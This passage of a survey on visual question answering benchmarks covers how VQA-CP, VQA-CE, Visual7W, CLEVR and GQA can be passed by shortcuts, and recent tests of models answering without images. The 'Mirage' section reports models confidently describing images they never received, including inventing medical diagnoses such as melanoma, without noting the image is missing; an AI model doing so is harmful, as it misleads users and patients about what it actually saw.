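The second critique, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined how researchers were using VQA-CP. Its subtitle refers to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The paper identifies three faulty practices:

1. Most methods relied on knowing how VQA-CP was built. Some used the question's opening words, from which the dataset's creators made the division, and many benefited from the test frequencies being roughly the inverse of the training frequencies.
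2. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training.
3. To show that a method did no harm on familiar data, researchers retrained it on VQA v2 and tested that second copy. The copy that had scored well on VQA-CP never faced questions with its own training frequencies.

The second practice, choosing settings on the test set, reveals information about the test's answer frequencies, which the benchmark is supposed to keep unknown. It is understandable because questions held back from training have different answer frequencies from the test set, so scores on them are a poor guide to the test score.

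To show how much the first practice can achieve, the researchers wrote a program that ignores the image and uses only the opening words of the question. It counts the training answers for each question type and picks one at random, weighted by the inverse of its frequency. If "no" makes up 80% of the answers to a type and "yes" 20%, the weights are 1/0.8 and 1/0.2, so the program answers "yes" 80% of the time. An answer that is never the majority in training can presumably still be counted because some annotators gave it.

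This program scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any published method in the paper's comparison. On "other" questions it scored 0.02%, because there are too many possible answers to guess from. On questions held back from training, with the original frequencies, it scored 55.36% on yes/no questions and 11.12% on number questions.

Another trick was to take an ordinary BUTD network and always reject its top-ranked answer. This raised yes/no accuracy from 42.98% to 82.44%, but halved accuracy on "other" questions. The yes/no gain came from reversing the network's answers, so it is not evidence of better vision.

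The paper's third demonstration, called the random-image regularizer, resembles real methods more closely. It pairs each training question with the image from a different question and penalizes the network for giving the correct answer a high probability, since the substituted image doesn't support that answer. If "What color is the banana?" is paired with a picture of a bus, for example, the network learns to avoid "yellow". The penalty falls most often on common answers because they are most often correct. The table gives accuracies in percent.

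| | VQA-CP test | Held-back VQA-CP training questions | After retraining on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BUTD | 38.82 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| Random-image regularizer, moderate | 51.15 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| Random-image regularizer, strong | 55.37 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

The strong version gained 16.6 points on the test but lost 10.5 on questions like those it had trained on. If it had been retrained on VQA v2, it would have lost only 2.7 points. The answer frequencies in VQA v2 are more even, so a method that works against them has less effect.

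The overall score is unreliable. A BUTD network trained only on "other" questions scored 45.96% on that part of the test. A system that used this network for "other" questions and the inverted guesser for the rest would score about 57% overall, more than counterfactual VQA's best result. The system would have to identify each question's type, which a simple classifier can do for more than 99% of questions.

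### The gains on open questions

Guessing barely works on "other" questions, so progress there is more meaningful. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* compares the random-image regularizer with three earlier methods, all trained only on these questions. Unshuffling divides the training data into subsets and favors patterns that hold in all of them. Gradient supervision learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers. Actively Seeking looks up relevant data when given a question.

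| Method | Held-back training questions, before and after | VQA-CP test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Random-image regularizer | 59.14 → 56.89 | 45.96 → 47.95 |
| Unshuffling | 54.74 → 53.98 | 43.33 → 48.06 |
| Gradient supervision | 54.74 → 56.10 | 43.33 → 44.70 |
| Actively Seeking | 45.46 → 46.79 | 31.09 → 34.25 |

These gains are much smaller than the headline gains in VQA-CP papers, but they seem partly real. Gradient supervision and Actively Seeking improved both scores, which is hard to explain by working against the training frequencies. The random-image regularizer improved the test score at all nine strengths the researchers tried, so its gain doesn't depend on a lucky setting. Unshuffling had the largest gain, but it works best on VQA-CP when its subsets follow the questions' opening words, a choice that again relies on knowing how the test was made.

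For continued use of VQA-CP, the critics recommended testing a single trained model both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, with 8,000 randomly chosen training questions for the in-distribution test, and concentrating on "other" questions. They also recommended tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method, repeating small improvements with several random seeds, and checking that a regularizer's effect grows with its strength. For future benchmarks, they suggested several data splits with different kinds and degrees of change, because a method can adapt to any single split.

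### Scores since the critiques

VQA-CP remains in wide use. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still uses VQA v2 as the in-distribution test alongside VQA-CP v2.

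Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, report one of the highest scores for a method built on BUTD, 61.94% on VQA-CP v2 compared with 39.77% for BUTD alone. The score rose to 89.19% on yes/no questions and to 52.63% on number questions, where the inverted guesser had scored only three points lower in 2020. On "other" questions it rose from 45.82% to 50.21%, which accounts for only about 2.4 points of the 22-point overall gain.

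Their paper helps explain why earlier methods did poorly on number questions. In BUTD, the strength of one feature falls steadily as the number of objects in the picture rises, except that it is higher for two objects than for one. Zhao and Jiang attribute this to the large number of training questions with the answer "2". A question-only network can't represent this distortion, because it lies in how the main network processes images. When they also gave the image to the bias network for counting questions, number accuracy rose from 21.55% to 47.65%. A test with inverted answer frequencies still can't show how much of that gain comes from better counting.

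Their method raised the accuracy of the pretrained model LXMERT on "other" questions from 48.16% to 62.76% and lowered its accuracy on VQA v2 by only 1.4 points. This result is more promising than the one for BUTD. But LXMERT's usual pretraining data include questions from VQA v2, so the model may have been trained on some of the test questions, unless the researchers repeated the pretraining without them.

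Zhao and Jiang also point out that many papers leave out their results on VQA v2, where these methods tend to lose accuracy. Their comparison lists six other methods from 2024 and 2025 with BUTD and gives no VQA v2 score for three of them.

### What better grounding should predict

These experiments leave open what accuracy ought to reveal about grounding. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, answer with a rule for an ideal test, one that nobody can pass by shortcuts:

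correct answer → correct reasoning and correct grounding

Better grounding need not raise accuracy, because a network can find the banana and still misjudge its color. In a real test, a model can also use shortcuts to raise its accuracy without better grounding. The rule does imply that an ideal test would have no correct answers with bad grounding, and researchers can check this prediction.

To check whether models relied on the relevant parts of the image, Reich and Schultz compared a network's answer with its answers when it received only the relevant objects or only the irrelevant ones. Grounding was good if the relevant objects were enough to reproduce the answer and the irrelevant ones were not. On the rare-answer questions of GQA-OOD, BUTD answered 43.72% correctly, but only 15.82% of all questions had both a correct answer and good grounding. On VQA-CP v2, 14.16% of answers were correct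 with good grounding and 36.15% were correct with bad grounding. (These add up to more than the listed accuracy of 41.53%, perhaps because the count treats partly correct answers as correct.) Changing the answer frequencies therefore had not made good grounding necessary for a correct answer.

Reich and Schultz then built a test in which a model can rarely answer correctly without good grounding, meaning reliance on the relevant objects. Their networks receive a list of objects with names, attributes and positions instead of a photograph. For questions whose answer is an object's name, such as "cat", Reich and Schultz replaced that object in the list with up to ten others from the same category, such as a dog or a bird. This changes the right answer but not the question. BUTD's accuracy was 40.09% on the original questions and 16.27% on the altered ones. Only 3.70% of the altered questions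 had a correct answer with bad grounding.

Object detectors often miss or mislabel the object a question is about, so relying on their output helps a network less during training. Reich and Schultz corrected the training input so that it always contained accurate information about the relevant objects, without changing how common each answer was. BUTD's accuracy on the altered questions rose from 16.27% to 64.36%, and its accuracy on the original questions rose slightly, to 41.67%. Three other networks improved by similar amounts.

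Unlike the gains from random cues or inverted guessing, this one came with better grounding. Of the altered questions, 61.42% now had a correct answer with good grounding. The gain also fits the GQA-OOD result, where a model with perfect object recognition lost little accuracy on rare answers. But the altered test also used object lists, so the experiment shows that networks can learn to rely on accurate visual information, not that they would extract it from a photograph.

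## Does needing the image mean needing to reason about it?

A model can base its answer on an object in the picture and still do very little reasoning. Suppose it answers "tennis" whenever the question contains the words "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It needs the image to detect the racket. With a similar rule for baseball bats, it can answer correctly for both photographs in a VQA v2 pair. But if someone asks "What sport field is in the background?" about a photograph with a racket and a soccer field, it will still answer "tennis".

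### Rules that match words with objects

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training data for rules like this one. The tennis rule is one they found. It gives the right answer to 98.05% of the 667 training questions it applies to, and to 98.97% of 291 validation questions. The search works as follows:

1. An object detector lists the objects in each photograph. Each training example then becomes an unordered set containing the words of the question, the detected objects and the answer.
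2. A program finds combinations that include an answer and occur in at least about eight examples. The answer becomes the rule's prediction, and the other items become its condition.
3. The program discards rules that are right less than 30% of the time. If two rules have the same condition, it keeps the more accurate one. It also drops a longer rule when a shorter version predicts the same answer more accurately.

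Because the sets have no order, a rule can't use an object's position or its relation to anything else. The search produced about 1.12 million rules, and roughly 90% of them combine words with objects. Some use words alone. For example, one rule gives the answer "white" when a question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow", which is wrong when the question is about a snow suit that is pink.

The researchers used the rules to divide the VQA v2 validation questions into 147,681 "easy" ones, for which at least one matching rule gives the right answer, and 63,298 "counterexamples", for which every matching rule is wrong. This test, VQA-CE, can evaluate any model trained on VQA v2, whereas VQA-CP requires retraining. The table shows accuracies in percent and includes three of the methods for training against the prior. The VQA-CP scores come from separate copies of the models trained on that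 dataset.

| Model | All validation questions | Easy | Counterexamples | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 44.12 | 58.61 | 11.59 | 15.95 |
| BUTD | 63.52 | 76.69 | 33.91 | 39.74 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 80.50 | 39.24 | not tested |
| BUTD with RUBi | 61.88 | 75.03 | 32.25 | 44.23 |
| BUTD with Learned-mixin and entropy penalty | 61.15 | 73.12 | 34.26 | 52.05 |
| BUTD with random-image regularizer | 63.34 | 76.21 | 34.41 | 55.37 |

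The three training methods raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP by 4 to 16 points, but none raised its score on the counterexamples by more than half a point. This is further evidence that their success on VQA-CP depended on how that dataset changes the answer frequencies.

The low scores on counterexamples don't prove that the networks follow these rules. Questions that no simple rule answers correctly probably also include more unusual scenes and ambiguous answers, which would be hard for any model. The rules are also fairly weak on their own. Choosing each answer by a vote among the matching rules scored 42.26% on the full validation set, well below BUTD.

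For more direct evidence, Dancette and colleagues compared the networks' answers with those of individual rules. One rule answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong on four. BUTD and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" to all 31, including the four where the rule is wrong, while a question-only network never gave that answer. Among a million rules, some will agree with a network by chance, and one of the published examples covers only three questions. The skateboard rule is better evidence, although some of its four errors could be due to people writing a different name for the same activity.

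### Nine kinds of shortcut

In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built a separate test for each of nine shortcuts. They merged the VQA v2 training and validation questions and set a random quarter aside for testing. Each test consists of the questions in that quarter whose answers are rare for a given cue, with "rare" defined as in GQA-OOD. The cue can be the question's opening words, a keyword, an object in the image, or a combination of these.

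They find the keyword by counting how often a word and the correct answer occur together and comparing that count with the number expected by chance. Suppose that "grass" appears in 20 of 1,000 questions and "green" is the answer to 50. We would expect them to occur together once by chance. If they occur together 15 times, "grass" is a strong cue for "green".

The table gives accuracies in percent, with example cues from a question about a vase.

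| Cue | Example | BUTD | BUTD with Learned-mixin | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "what color" | 32.43 | 33.36 | 36.46 |
| Keyword | "vase" | 45.10 | 43.97 | 51.95 |
| Two keywords | "vase", "flowers" | 56.06 | 54.76 | 64.17 |
| Opening words and keyword | "what color", "vase" | 55.29 | 53.23 | 63.22 |
| Object | potted plant | 33.39 | 33.72 | 37.69 |
| Two objects | potted plant, vase | 41.31 | 41.39 | 46.40 |
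| Opening words and object | "what color", potted plant | 46.45 | 46.15 | 53.54 |
| Keyword and object | "vase", potted plant | 54.29 | 51.14 | 62.46 |
| Opening words, keyword and object | "what color", "vase", potted plant | 56.92 | 54.97 | 67.44 |
| Ordinary test questions | | 65.20 | 56.89 | 72.21 |

Every model did worse on all nine tests than on ordinary questions. Learned-mixin improved BUTD by less than a point on three tests and made it worse on the other six. Those three improvements are not independent, because 79% of the questions in the opening-words test are also in the single-object test.

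LXMERT beat BUTD on every test, and Si and colleagues conclude that better joint representations of text and images help more than methods that target a single shortcut. They may be right, but LXMERT may have been pretrained on some of the test questions, as with VQA-CP.

### When the options give away the answer

Multiple-choice questions allow another kind of shortcut. In *Visual7W*, Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) collected four-option questions about photographs. For questions with written answers, workers invented the three wrong options after reading the question and the correct answer, but without seeing the photograph.

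A network that received only the question and options scored 46.2%, compared with 52.1% when it also received the image. Guessing at random would score 25%. People scored 35.3% without the image and 96.6% with it. The network's score without the image excludes questions whose options are regions of the image, but on most of the other questions, the image also raised its score only slightly. The gain was about two points for "when", "why" and "how" questions, and 13 points for "where" questions.

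Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, removed the question as well. Their network scored how likely each option was to be correct and chose the highest-scoring one. With only the options, it was right 52.9% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier network with the question and the image. Its accuracy rose to 58.5% with the question added, 63.8% with the image added instead, and 67.1% with both.

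Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, found that this was possible because correct answers appeared too rarely as wrong options. On average, each correct answer in the training data served as a wrong option 7.2 times, when an even reuse of correct answers would have made it 10.7. A simple count can exploit this. With three wrong options per question, the chance that an option is correct is estimated as:

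times correct / (times correct + times wrong / 3)

An option that was correct 20 times and wrong 15 times in training scores 20 / (20 + 15/3), or 0.8. The wrong count is divided by three because each question has three wrong options. Options that never appeared in training score 0.5. Picking the option with the highest score was right 48.73% of the time.

People can also pick the right answer from the image and the options without seeing the question. For "What animal is running?", someone who writes the wrong options without seeing the photograph might choose "tiger", "lion" and "cat". If the photograph shows a dog, recognizing the dog is enough to pick the right option. People who saw the photograph and the options but not the question were right 75.3% of the time.

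Chao and colleagues propose that wrong options should be plausible given the question alone, plausible given the image alone, and correct about as often as they are wrong across the dataset. Few single options meet the first two conditions together, so they gave each question three wrong options of each type:

- Three are correct answers to similar questions about other photographs, so they fit the question.
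- Three are correct answers to other questions about the same photograph, so they fit the image.

A program then removes options that are too similar to the correct answer. The table shows, in percent, how the change affected a simple network on Visual7W.

| Input | Original options | Options from the same photograph | Options from similar questions | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 17.7 |
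| Image and options | 62.4 | 27.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 |
| Question and options | 58.2 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Question, image and options | 65.7 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

When all the wrong options came from the same photograph, the network scored 84.1% with or without the image. Answers to different questions are often different kinds of thing, so only one option may make sense for a question that starts with "What color". With both types of wrong option, the image added 14.2 points, up from 7.5 originally, and the question added 28.4 points, up from 3.3.

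People still scored 84.1% on the new options, down from 88.4%. Chao and colleagues attribute the drop to having seven options instead of four, but some of the new options were also ambiguous. The program failed to remove some synonyms because its similarity measure rated "lady" and "woman" as less alike than "cat" and "dog". The procedure makes little difference for yes/no questions, because the only sensible wrong option for "yes" is "no".

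Better options still don't guarantee reasoning. A model that matches "sport" with a racket can choose "tennis" from any list that contains it.

### CLEVR: questions with known steps

Another approach is to generate the questions and images together, so that researchers know which steps lead to each answer. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 rendered scenes of three to ten simple objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, with two possible sizes, two materials and eight colors. A program generated about a million questions from 90 templates, each with several possible wordings.

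Every question comes with a small program that computes its answer from a list of the objects in the scene. For example, suppose a scene contains a small brown cube in front, a gray cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" runs like this:

1. *Scene* returns all three objects.
2. *Filter shape: cylinder* keeps the gray cylinder.
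3. *Unique* checks that there is exactly one cylinder.
4. *Relate: behind* finds everything behind the cylinder, which is the large cube.
5. *Filter shape: cube* keeps the large cube.
6. *Unique* checks that there is exactly one such cube.
7. *Query color* returns "brown".

If the scene had two cubes behind the cylinder, step 6 would fail and the generator would reject the question. It also rejects questions with unnecessary references, such as one that mentions the cylinder when the scene has only one cube. It discards some other questions so that the answers to each template are about equally common.

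Even so, a model doesn't have to follow all seven steps. Both cubes in this scene are brown, so it could ignore the cylinder and name the color of either cube. Johnson and colleagues shortened each program by removing steps for as long as the answer stayed the same. In the example, this leaves four steps: find all the objects, keep the cubes, pass them on and report their color. On questions about an object's properties, the networks' accuracy did not depend on the length of the original program, but it was lower when the shortened program was longer. Similarly, a model may be able to find a purple cube "in front of" a sphere just by looking in the front half of the picture.

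*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) reports overall CLEVR scores of 47.0% for a question-only network, 69.8% for a network with attention over the image, and 92.6% for people. The question-only network was no better than chance on questions about an object's color, scoring 12.2% with eight possible colors. It did better on questions about whether an object exists, scoring 61.8%. One possible reason is that a longer description, such as "large red cube" instead of "red cube", is less likely to match any object, which makes "no" a better guess.

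The known steps helped locate specific weaknesses, such as difficulty comparing colors. The attention network answered 83.3% of color questions correctly, but only 55.5% of questions about whether two objects had the same color.

The same 2017 paper introduced a network that translates each question into a program and runs it with a small network for each step. The full network scored 96.9% after training with 700,000 programs, and 95.4% with only 18,000. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) reports 96.8% for a network trained without programs, using only images, questions and answers. Trained models had therefore passed the human score by 2018, which left little room for CLEVR to show further progress.

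Networks that scored well on the ordinary test did worse on new combinations of shape and color. In a variant called CLEVR-CoGenT, training cubes are always gray, blue, brown or yellow, and training cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. The test swaps the two sets of colors. Guessing an object's color from its shape requires the image, but it is a shortcut that fails when the colors are swapped. On questions about the color of cubes and cylinders, the attention network dropped from 85% to 51%. The program-based network dropped from 96.6% to 73.7% across all questions.

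### GQA: generated questions about photographs

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied the same idea to photographs. Each of its 113,018 photographs has a scene graph, in which people listed the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A scene graph might record that an apple is red and lies to the left of a refrigerator. A program uses these graphs to fill in 524 question patterns, and it can add reasoning steps by nesting descriptions, as in "What color is the apple to the left of the white refrigerator?"

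This produced 22 million questions, whose answers were as unevenly distributed as the contents of the photographs. The researchers grouped the questions first by the kind of answer, such as color, and then more narrowly, such as the color of apples. Starting with the most common answer in each group, they discarded questions until the common answers no longer outnumbered the rest by too much, while keeping the answers in their original order of frequency.

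Suppose that 70 questions about apples have the answer "red", 20 "green" and 10 "yellow". Discarding 40 of the "red" questions leaves 30, 20 and 10. Always guessing "red" now scores 50% instead of 70%, and the entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.46 bits, but red is still the most common color. Hudson and Manning prefer this to changing the answer frequencies as VQA-CP does, which they think may unfairly penalize models for learning real properties of the data. Across the dataset, balancing raised the entropy of the answers by 72% and left 1.7 million questions. GQA-OOD later used the remaining unevenness to separate common answers from rare ones.

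GQA also tests whether a model's answers agree with each other. If the apple is red, the answer to "Is the apple red?" must be "yes" and the answer to "Is the apple green?" must be "no". The programs make it possible to find these related questions automatically. If Q is the set of questions that a model answered correctly, and E(q) is the set of questions whose answers follow from question q and its answer, then:

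consistency = average over q in Q of the accuracy on E(q)

The table shows results in percent. Open questions have many possible answers, while binary questions have two. MAC is a network designed to answer questions in several steps.

| | All questions | Open | Binary | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 41.07 | 22.69 | 61.90 | 68.68 |
| Basic network with image | 46.55 | 31.80 | 63.26 | 74.57 |
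| BUTD | 49.74 | 34.83 | 66.64 | 78.71 |
| MAC | 54.06 | 38.91 | 71.23 | 81.59 |
| People | 89.3 | 87.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |

Hudson and Manning argue that consistency is harder to achieve by guessing than accuracy is. The metric can reveal that a model contradicts itself, but the question-only network scored 68.68% on consistency, and a model can be perfectly consistent without using the image. Suppose a model answers as if every apple were red. It answers "red" to the first question, "yes" when asked if the apple is red and "no" when asked if it is green. All three answers are correct for photographs of red apples and wrong for photographs of green ones, so the questions about green apples don't enter Q.

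### Control over the questions, and what it costs

Generated questions let researchers control answer frequencies and test one step at a time. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* adds that CLEVR's design avoids much of the ambiguity in people's questions and annotations about photographs. This is an advantage over VQA v2, where a wrong answer could come from poor vision, poor reasoning or a different choice of words.

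However, a model can learn patterns in the generated data. CLEVR has only 96 possible combinations of shape, size, material and color, and Hudson and Manning argue that a network can memorize them. CLEVR's creators warned that a hand-written system with knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well on it but fail on real images, and they recommended using CLEVR alongside other datasets. Template regularities remain a problem in recent benchmarks of spatial questions.

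GQA has a wider range of objects and wordings, but its questions themselves contain clues to the answers. MAC's accuracy rose with the number of words in a question and fell with the number of reasoning steps, perhaps because longer questions reveal more about the answer. Wording also adds to the difficulty. MAC scored 53.8% when given the questions in English and 59.7% when given their programs instead.

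GQA's vocabulary of 3,097 words covers 88.8% of VQA's questions, but GQA has no "why" questions and none that require outside knowledge or reading text in the image. The MAC model scored 52.1% on VQA after training only on GQA, compared with 68.3% after training on VQA itself. The skills it learned on GQA partly carry over to VQA, though some of the 52.1% may come from priors that the two datasets share.

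When Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues asked people to write questions about CLEVR images, many of the questions used words or required kinds of reasoning that CLEVR's template-generated questions did not. After further training on these questions, the program-based network was about nine points more accurate than the best competing model. Learning separate steps seems to have helped with freer language, though the network still needed examples of it.

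## Can current models still answer without the image?

Current models can still answer questions on many benchmarks without the image. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 58% to 63% of the questions in three video benchmarks without the video, while random guessing would score 10% to 25%. On some image benchmarks, though, recent models do little better than chance without the image.

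The question-only network of 2015 learned its priors from the training questions in VQA v1. A vision-language model is pretrained on a large part of the public web, so it may be able to answer questions without the image even on a benchmark it has never trained on. The web also contains many of the benchmarks, so the model may have trained on the test questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination.

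In 2015 researchers ran the blind test by training a separate network without images. Today they usually give the finished model the question without the image.

### Describing images that aren't there

When a question refers to a missing image, current models often answer as if they had received it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage" for cases where a model describes visual details of an image it never received, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. A model can still reach the right answer this way. The paper distinguishes mirages from hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to an otherwise valid task, such as describing a picture it did receive.

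To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without images. GPT-5 graded the responses, classifying as mirages those that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

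The invented details were often precise. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each described features that supported its answer. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported 98 people in a crowd. When three models were asked to identify the celestial object in the same missing image, one answered Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon.

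Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was one of the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including urgent ones such as melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. If an upload fails, a patient could therefore receive a false diagnosis instead of an error message. However, the prompts stated that there was one attachment, which gave the model a false reason to expect an image. Mirages were rarer in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces, but they returned when the prompt included the same statement.

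Other wording also affects how often models produce mirages. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

These rates also depend on how researchers define and detect a mirage. The judge counted a response as a mirage unless the model acknowledged that the image was missing, so a bare guess counted even if it described no image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses almost the same judging prompt for blank, noisy and unrelated images. Its basic prompt tells the model to answer without explanation and to give only a letter if there are options. A model that follows this instruction cannot mention a problem with the image, so part of its mirage rate comes from following the required format.

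### How much accuracy remains

Asadi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images:

- VQA-RAD has yes/no questions about radiology images.
- MicroVQA has questions about microscopy images.
- MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions.
- MMMU-Pro has college-level questions in 30 subjects.
- Video-MME and Video-MMMU have questions about videos.

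The prompts were the same in both conditions, so in the blind runs they still referred to an image. The researchers summarize the results with a "mirage score":

mirage score = blind score / sighted score × 100%

The models' mirage scores averaged 70% to 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and were highest for the medical ones.

Asadi and colleagues also report that the blind score was higher than the vision gain (the sighted score minus the blind score) for every model on every benchmark. This means that each model kept more than half of its sighted score without the image. They conclude that the non-visual part of each model's performance was larger than the visual part.

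A model that guesses at random without the image can also meet this condition. On yes/no questions, its blind score is about 50%, so the vision gain is at most about 50 points. The comparison is therefore uninformative for VQA-RAD, because any model that guesses blind and has a sighted score below 100% meets the condition. With four options, random guessing meets it if the sighted score is below 50%, and with five options if it is below 40%.

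With images, the models scored well above those limits on the other image benchmarks, so chance alone can't explain the results there. For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues list how many questions each answered correctly without images, as part of a method for filtering benchmarks. The table converts these counts to percentages. Chance is 20% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four. The last two columns are in percentage points.

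| Benchmark | Model | Blind score | Sighted score | Vision gain | Blind score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 17.7 | 23.8 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 36.7 | 12.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
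| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 39.9 | 17.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 28.1 | 22.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 36.4 | 19.6 |

Two of these nine pairings contradict the claim about every pairing, because the gain from the images was larger than the blind score. Gemini 3 Pro gained 36.7 points on MicroVQA, where its blind score was 32.1%, and 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM, where its blind score was 37.9%. Perhaps the counts come from a different run. Subtracting chance from the blind score leaves a number larger than the vision gain in only five of the nine pairings.

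The mirage score has the same problem with chance. On these counts, the three models average about 63% on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 had scored as well without the images as with them, the average for all four models would be only about 72%. The 99% at the top of the range must come from another benchmark, most likely VQA-RAD. On that benchmark, a model that scores 75% with the images would get a mirage score of 67% by tossing a coin without them.

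Still, all nine blind scores are at least 12 points above chance, and most are more than 20 points above. The models answered many supposedly visual questions without images, but their scores rose 17 to 40 points when they had the images. Gemini 3 Pro gained the most on all three benchmarks.

### Where blind scores are close to chance

*HumanVQA* draws its 960 items from ten benchmarks, most of which test details or relations in everyday scenes. The original questions had two to five options, but *HumanVQA* keeps only the correct one and one randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 50%. The blind scores of 49% to 60% are therefore much less impressive than similar scores on MMMU-Pro.

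| Model | Blind score | Sighted score | Vision gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.2 | 93.5 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54.3 | 88.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2 | 88.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6 | 87.0 | 27.4 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 8.7 |

Without the image, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only five points above the 50% expected from a coin toss. It still meets the condition in *Mirage*, because that score is higher than the number of points it gained when given the image.

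A rough correction makes benchmarks with different numbers of options easier to compare. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share k of the questions without the image, and guesses at random on the rest, where it is right with probability c. Its blind score is then b = k + (1 − k)c, which gives:

k = (b − c) / (1 − c)

On HumanVQA, k is about 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19% for GPT-4.1. On MedXpertQA-MM, it is 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correction for guessing is approximate, because a model that can rule out some options will do better than chance without knowing the answer.

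Random guessing is also the wrong baseline if some answers are more common than others. In October 2026, researchers removed the images from a set of 3D-reasoning tasks and tested three open models, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Most of the tasks were about computer-generated objects made of colored blocks. On a yes/no task about the symmetry of an object's outline, each model scored the same with and without images, between 56% and 58%. Always answering "no" would have scored 58%, so the models showed no sign of using the images even when they had them.

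The largest drop without the images was 60 points, for Gemma4-31B on the question of whether an object has a column above a certain height. Its score fell from 83% to 23%, while that of Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 90% to 77%. Without the images, Qwen3.5-27B always gave the answer that was correct for 77% of the objects, and Gemma4-31B always gave the other one. The size of a drop can therefore depend on which answer a model gives when it has no image, so the larger drop doesn't mean that Gemma4-31B relied more on the images. Comparing the blind score with the score of the best constant answer, and looking at the answers themselves, reveals this problem.

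### Video questions without the video

One might expect videos to be harder to do without, since the answer can depend on events spread over many minutes. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice video benchmarks, giving them only the question and the options, with no subtitles. The table shows some of the blind scores, in percent. (VideoMME and VideoMMMU are the same two video benchmarks as in *Mirage*.)

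| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40% to 60% of the questions. Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses, but after a correction for chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro could still work out about 44% of the answers on VideoMME, 57% on VideoMMMU and 54% on MMVU from the text.

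They also report that larger and newer models often have higher blind scores but no greater vision gain, and sometimes a smaller one. These models' vision may still be improving. A model that scores 60% blind can gain at most 40 points from the video, and it may now answer from text some questions that an earlier model could answer only by using the video. The trend isn't universal, since Gemini 3 Pro gained about twice as much from images as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the benchmarks in *Mirage*.

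### Training only on questions that need the video

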